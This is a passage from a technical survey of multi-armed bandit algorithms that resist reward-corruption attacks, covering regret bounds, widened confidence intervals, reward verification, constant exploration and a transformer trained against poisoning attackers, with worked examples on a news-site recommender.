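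The learner does not need to know C. With d_i again standing for arm i's shortfall from the best arm, the regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, of order

Σ_i [ KC log(KT/δ) + log T ] / d_i · log(KT/δ),

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. It grows in proportion to the corruption and does not jump to a linear loss. Without an attack, the price is one extra logarithmic factor compared with UCB. Some growth in C is unavoidable. Lykouris and colleagues prove that for any learner with logarithmic regret in the clean case, and any constant a > 0, there is a problem with corruption of order T^a in which the regret is also of order T^a with constant probability.

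*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) improved the bound. As Rangi and colleagues describe the method, the learner works in epochs and samples each arm in proportion to the inverse square of its estimated shortfall. It samples a poor-looking arm less often but never drops it, so an arm that looked bad because of early corruption can recover. The corruption now adds about KC to a regret of order (log T)² instead of multiplying it. For a fixed number of arms, a weak attacker therefore needs a budget proportional to T to cause linear regret.

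*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) studies an attacker who alters every arm's reward before the learner chooses, and it also covers groups of learners. In *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025), the attacker knows the probability that the learner pulls each arm but not which arm it pulls, and changes the expected rewards instead of the realised ones.

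These methods rely on randomness, but a strong attacker can act after seeing which arm the learner drew. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) explains why this is a problem for learners such as Exp3, which divide each observed reward by the probability of pulling that arm. If the learner pulls an arm with probability 0.01, each reward from that arm is multiplied by 100. A weak attacker's change to the arm takes effect in only one round in 100, so on average the large weight cancels out. A strong attacker can wait until the learner draws the arm before spending its budget, so each unit of change is multiplied by 100.

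### Widening the confidence intervals

A learner that knows an upper limit C on a strong attacker's budget can allow for the worst case. If it has N_i rewards from arm i, the attacker cannot have moved their average by more than C/N_i. For rewards between 0 and 1, Wang, Liu and colleagues add this amount to the usual radius:

√( log(2KT/δ) / N_i ) + C/N_i.

The learner pulls all remaining arms equally often and drops an arm when its average reward is below the highest average by more than twice the radius of the widened confidence interval. With high probability, every true mean lies inside its arm's interval, so the learner never drops the best arm. Lykouris and colleagues had already proposed such a rule for the weak attacker.

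An inferior arm must go once four radii are smaller than its shortfall d_i. Giving each term of the radius half of the shortfall shows that this happens after at most about

64 log(2KT/δ)/d_i² + 8C/d_i

pulls. Each of those pulls loses d_i, so the corruption costs at most about 8C per arm, however small the shortfall is. The total regret is of order

Σ_i (log T)/d_i + KC.

The earlier analysis by Lykouris and colleagues had a term C/d_i for each arm, which is much larger when arms are close. The new bound is the best possible up to constant factors.

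On the three-article news site, the attack that erases about 1,400 clicks makes a UCB learner lose about 199,000 of the 300,000 clicks it could expect over a million rounds. With C set to 1,400 and δ to 0.05, the widened intervals limit the second article to about 114,000 showings and the third to about 47,000, whatever the attacker does with that budget, so the learner loses at most about 21,000 clicks.

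This protection makes the learner lose more clicks on days without an attack. Ignoring chance, the learner would lose about 8,700 clicks before dropping both inferior articles, compared with about 1,100 with C set to 0. If the attacker's budget exceeds the learner's assumed C, the learner may permanently drop the best arm and suffer linear regret.

He, Zhou and colleagues instead limit the damage by giving less weight to rewards from actions whose estimates are still uncertain. This keeps the attacker's total influence on the estimates proportional to the attack budget C. With d features and a known budget, the regret over T rounds is of order d√T + dC, ignoring logarithmic factors.

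The learner usually does not know the attacker's budget, but it can set C to √(T/K), which is about 577 for the news site over a million rounds. If the real budget is no larger than this, regret stays of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. Otherwise, regret can be linear. Wang, Liu and colleagues give two methods that depend less on a single guess.

One method divides the run into phases, each twice as long as the last, and assumes a smaller attack budget in later phases. Once the assumed budget is below the real one, the learner may wrongly drop the best arm. By then it collects so many rewards per arm in each phase that the attacker can shift the averages only slightly, so an arm nearly as good as the best remains. The total loss from such mistakes is at most of order KC².

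The other method prepares about log₂ T copies of a learner with widened intervals, with each copy built for a different budget (2, 4, 8 and so on). A second bandit algorithm treats the copies as arms and learns which one performs best. The bound depends on which bandit algorithm chooses among the copies.

| Learner | Must it know C? | Regret, apart from logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|
| Widened intervals | Yes | Σ_i 1/d_i + KC |
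| Widened intervals with C set to √(T/K) | No | √(KT) for budgets up to √(T/K), possibly linear above |
| Phases with a shrinking assumed budget | No | √(KT) + KC² |
| Several copies, chosen by CORRAL | No | KC√T |
| Several copies, chosen by EXP3.P | No | √(KC) T^(2/3) |

The square in the third bound is unavoidable for a learner whose regret without an attack is of order √T. If its regret were T^(1/2) + C^b with b below 2, a budget of order √T would cause regret of only T^(b/2), which is less than linear and so contradicts the impossibility result. The bound in the last row stays below linear for budgets up to about T^(2/3), but that learner has regret of order T^(2/3) even without an attack.

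Wang, Liu and colleagues tested these learners over 200,000 rounds on ten arms that pay 0 or 1, with means from 0.45 to 0.90. The attacker followed the strategy of Jun and colleagues until it had used up a budget of 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000. Learners that knew the budget had sublinear regret at every budget, while the older methods did poorly. Among learners that did not know the budget, the layered learner of Lykouris and colleagues did well without an attack but failed at 9,000, where only the learners that choose among several copies kept their regret sublinear.

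The theory does not explain this success at the largest budget. With ten arms and C = 9,000, KC is 90,000, which is also the most that any learner could lose in 200,000 rounds on this problem. The bounds for an unknown budget are even larger. The attack strategy predates these learners, and one designed for them might do more harm.

*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Tajdini and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show that weak and strong attackers lead to different achievable regret when rewards are linear in d features. Di and Gu also let the genuine rewards change from round to round. Their learner limits how far any one observation can move its estimates, so a strong attacker gains nothing by waiting for rare actions. With K actions and a known corruption budget C, its regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors. The first term matches the best known rate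 without corruption, and the second matches the lower bound on the corruption term. Di and Gu also cover infinitely many actions, but their method for that case is too slow to compute when d is large.

### Verifying some of the rewards

No method that relies on recorded rewards alone can resist an attacker with an unlimited budget. Rangi and colleagues therefore let the learner pay for a secure channel or an audit that reveals the genuine reward in rounds it chooses.

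Their simplest learner verifies every reward while it searches for the best arm. Once its error probability is down to 1/T, it pulls the arm it has chosen for the rest of the run and ignores all later rewards, so tampering with them has no effect. However much the attacker changes, the expected regret is of order Σ_i (log T)/d_i and the expected number of verified rewards is of order Σ_i (log T)/d_i². For the news site and a million rounds, the second sum is about 1,700 before constant factors, so the site would have to verify only a small share of its rewards.

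This search has a small chance of not ending within the horizon. A second learner, Secure-UCB, avoids the problem by mixing verification into UCB and has bounds of the same order. Rangi and colleagues also prove that about log T verified rewards are necessary. If a learner verifies only (log T)^(1−a) rewards, for some a between 0 and 1, an attacker can make its regret grow faster than logarithmically.

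Halving the gap between the arms' means quadruples the number of verified rewards. If the learner can verify at most B rewards and the attacker's budget is unlimited, then on some problem the regret is at least of order T√(K/B), because with only B trustworthy rewards the learner cannot reliably tell apart arms whose means differ by less than about √(K/B).

Limited verification still helps if the attacker's budget is also limited. Against a weak attacker, Rangi and colleagues combine limited verification with the method of Gupta, Koren and Talwar. For a fixed number of arms, the damage is then at most of order min(C, T/√B), up to logarithmic factors. They sketch a similar result for a strong attacker with a known budget and leave the case of an unknown budget open.

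The defence works only if the attacker cannot tamper with the verified channel. If the news site checks its clicks against records that pass through the same compromised message queue, the attacker can alter those records too.

### Exploring at a constant rate

Zuo gives up on low regret and asks what share of the best possible reward a learner can keep. The benchmark is to earn at least

(1 − ε) · T μ_best − o(T)

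in genuine rewards against any strong attacker whose budget is a vanishing share of T. No learner can have ε = 0. If its regret is sublinear without an attack, the impossibility result supplies an attack that takes a fixed share of the reward, and if its regret is linear, it already loses such a share.

The learner can limit the damage through the constant exploration mentioned earlier. In every round, it pulls each arm other than the apparent best with probability ρ = ε/K. After about C/(ρd_i) rounds, arm i has about C/d_i rewards, and a total change of C can no longer move that arm's average by more than roughly d_i. From then on, the learner usually identifies the best arm. It does not need to know C, but its regret grows linearly even when nobody attacks.

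Zuo tested this on two arms that give a reward of 0 or 1, with means 0.5 and 0.2, over 100,000 rounds. The attacker had a budget of 1,000 and turned every 1 from the better arm into a 0 until the budget ran out. Learners that explored more found the better arm sooner but lost more reward in the long run.

The attacker's budget lasts for about 2,000 pulls of the better arm. After that, the learner pulls this arm only when it explores, until another 1,333 genuine rewards raise the arm's average from 0 to above 0.2. The next table does not include random variation.

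| Exploration probability ρ | Rounds until the better arm leads | Reward lost out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | more than 100,000 | 29,400 |
| 0.05 | 66,700 | 19,500 |
| 0.1 | 33,300 | 11,000 |
| 0.2 | 16,700 | 9,000 |

The guarantee applies to very long horizons, and a low exploration rate offers almost no protection at 100,000 rounds. With ρ = 0.02, ε is 0.04 and the learner should eventually keep 96% of the best reward, but at that point it keeps only 41%.

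Zuo proves the same guarantee for a learner that favours arms with higher averages even when it explores. This learner pulls each arm with probability proportional to exp(λψ), where ψ is the ratio of the arm's average to the highest average and λ is 2 log(K/ε). It wastes fewer pulls on poor arms in normal operation, but it recovers more slowly from a severe attack. With two arms and ε = 0.2, an arm whose recorded average is 0 gets about 1% of the pulls, compared with 10% under the simpler rule.

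### Training a learner against attackers

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, train a learner to cope with tampering instead of deriving a rule for it. The learner is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. It takes the history of pulls and recorded rewards and outputs the next pull. They train it on many bandit problems at once, each with its own attacker. Each attacker learns to lower the learner's genuine reward, while the learner is trained to find the best arm from the poisoned history.

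The tests used five arms with means drawn between 0 and 1, normal noise of 0.3 and 500 rounds. The attacker added a fixed amount to each arm's rewards and could act in a random 40% of rounds. It aimed to do general harm and had no target arm. For comparison, the researchers included a robust version of UCB that leaves out each arm's largest and smallest rewards when computing averages. The table gives the average regret.

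| Learner | No attack | Attack trained against that learner | Random attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 | 38.1 |
| UCB with trimmed averages | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |

The transformer does far better than the other learners against trained attacks, but slightly worse against random changes, which were not part of its training. Its robustness also depends on the attacker behaving as it did in training. When Sasnauskas and colleagues used an attacker that adapts to the learner's past pulls, the transformer's regret rose to 88.1. Training it against adaptive attackers lowered this to 37.1, but raised its regret without an attack to 21.3.

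The method has no proven regret bound, and it needs training problems similar to the ones the learner will face. This training probably explains part of its advantage, since the transformer can give less weight to recorded rewards that would be implausible for any problem it has seen. UCB and Thompson sampling had no such training before the tests.
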